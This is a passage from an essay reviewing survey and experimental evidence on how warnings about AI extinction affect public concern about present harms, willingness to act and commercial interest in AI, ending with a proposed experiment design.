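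Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the subject rather than to differences in tone.

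Participants then answered questions about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

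| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
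| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is statistically significant. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, as the distraction claim predicts. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the third study's published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so if extinction headlines do make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

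People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend the warnings. In her announcement of the result, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom".

Participants answered soon after reading, so the experiments do not show what years of such headlines would do. The questionnaire also named the present harms for people to rate, and someone who has stopped thinking about biased software because the news is full of rogue AI may still call it a serious problem when asked. Hoes stated the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

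### Newspapers, foundations and legislatures

Warnings about extinction can distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however much its members care about discrimination. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

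The data on institutions are patchy. Extinction took up little space in the news that Allaham and colleagues studied. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

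Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches that directly tested whether attention to existential risk distracts from other AI issues. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, also rose slightly, while interest in copyright fell slightly. The analysis found no clear effect for most other topics. Its author worked in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction, and acknowledged that the statistical model probably left out other causes.

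The critics have most reason for concern about money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a supply of people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Work on present harms did not obviously lose funding as a result. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 for five years to $1.33 million for three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But we do not know what these groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and a foundation may take more than a few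 months to change its priorities.

Legislators have spent their time on a similar mixture of subjects. At Bletchley Park in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. That year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A count of hearing days or staff hours by subject, before and after May 2023, would be better evidence than these examples.

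### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard spent an hour hearing the case that superintelligence would kill everyone. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

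Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median probability they gave for human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The survey offered only seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from the 40–60 percent range to the next. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

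People who knew little about the subject changed their views most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This could be because the talk gave newcomers arguments that the experts already knew, but ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour in a room full of worried people, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped to find. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, and he has spent his career arguing for the conclusion the audience moved towards. The survey's anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but did not remove it. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that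 the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded", so a 70 percent answer is not a forecast of what will happen if governments step in.

The organisers could have solved part of this problem by accepting more sign-ups than the hall had seats, allocating the seats by lottery and also surveying the people who missed out. The study suggests that an hour of argument can make some interested people more worried. It does not show whether they became less worried about anything else. Soares wants to stop the companies, so he is a poor stand-in for the people who run them.

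### Why fear of extinction moves few people to act

Campaigners have a practical reason to study these messages. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand regulation, and they think that talk of extinction is a bad way to achieve this. They give three psychological reasons:

- **People avoid thinking about death.** A reminder of it makes them defend the beliefs they already hold.
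- **People underestimate exponential growth.** A forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feels unrealistic.
- **People engage more with things that relate to their own lives.** Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues took these reasons from earlier psychology research and did not test them on AI warnings. The first has the weakest support, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic finding of the theory behind it.

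In October 2025 they tested the messages by showing 1,063 Americans sets of four, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. The list had three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

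This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages persuaded anyone, since even the lowest-ranked of the 18 could have been persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme's possible messages. A single line about a chatbot therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

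*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may partly explain extinction's low score, since it is easier to be angry with someone over a data centre in one's town.

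These results count against the theory that companies talk about extinction to keep the public quiet about present harms, because people seem to respond to present harms anyway. They count less against a more cynical version, in which a company wants people to be impressed but passive and so might choose the subject that moves them least. Neither test measured whether people were impressed.

Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it also threatened everyone and did produce mass movements. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, a real accident should make warnings about AI more persuasive. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave some support to this. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and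 women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer saw warnings of catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

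The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Still, this is the most direct evidence available of how ordinary people react when someone cites the executives' warnings. Participants who feared a catastrophe and those who didn't both supported the six regulations Engagious tested in July, so the executives' warnings were not needed to win that support.

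### The experiment that is missing

To test the function claim, researchers would have to measure whether a warning makes people think more highly of a company's product, trust the company more, buy from it or invest in it, and whether the effect depends on who gives the warning. No published experiment seems to have compared an extinction warning from an executive with the same warning from an academic and a former employee. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's survey of the field, found no organisation that studies AI messages and messengers and then trains people to use the results. In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how powerful they thought AI was, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Their data are online, so someone could check whether the extinction headlines made AI seem more powerful.

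The closest experiment is about energy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits or costs, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read no text. The researchers measured most answers on scales from −100 to 100.

Good news raised people's interest in paying for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. Bad news had no clear effect on that interest, but it reduced people's intention to use AI by 9 points and raised support for regulating AI companies by 5. Who delivered the news made almost no difference. If warnings about extinction worked the same way, they would be poor advertising. But critics think talk of extinction sells AI by making it sound powerful, and a text about electricity bills doesn't do that. Scientists and journalists also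 have less to gain from the message than a chief executive does.

Corporate buyers may react differently from the public because, in Merchant's theory, they buy AI for fear of falling behind. The evidence on them also counts against the theory. When researchers showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, the one about AI displacing workers reduced the managers' intention to adopt AI, and to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect. A video about productivity made no significant difference on average. However, the managers may have been protecting their teams or themselves, so they may not react the same way to warnings about extinction, which does not threaten one department more than another.

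A direct test could use three messages and three speakers. One message would warn that AI may cause human extinction, another would present AI as equally powerful but safe, as Zuckerberg does, and the third would describe AI as an ordinary product. Each participant would read one message, attributed to an executive, an academic or a former employee, and a control group would read nothing. The researchers should use real quotations. For the warning, they could use the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei and Bengio both signed, and the third speaker could be a former employee willing to endorse it.

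Participants would then make choices with real money. They would choose between a month's subscription to the executive's chatbot and a sum in cash, and divide $20 between shares in AI companies and a fund that follows the whole market, keeping whatever the investment was worth six months later. They would also rate AI's abilities and say whether they supported a law that would bind the executive's company. The experiment would need separate questions about trust in government and trust in industry, because *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the two had opposite relationships with support for AI policy.

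The most important comparison is between the warning and the message that describes superintelligence as powerful but safe. If people who read the warning buy more than people who read the safe message, fear helps to sell AI. If both groups buy more than the control group, but by about the same amount, the claim of power raises sales and the danger adds nothing. If the warning lowers sales, a company that gives it loses business. The comparison between speakers would show whether an executive gains trust by admitting a danger or loses it because people suspect a sales pitch.

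The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of people normally choose the subscription and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25 percent. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. That gives 16 × 0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,100 people. With nine combinations of message and speaker plus a control group, the experiment would need about 11,000 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

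That would test the public, but the critics' theory is mainly about investors and corporate buyers, who are harder to recruit. With only 200 purchasing managers in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, and would probably miss a smaller one even if it were worth billions to the companies.
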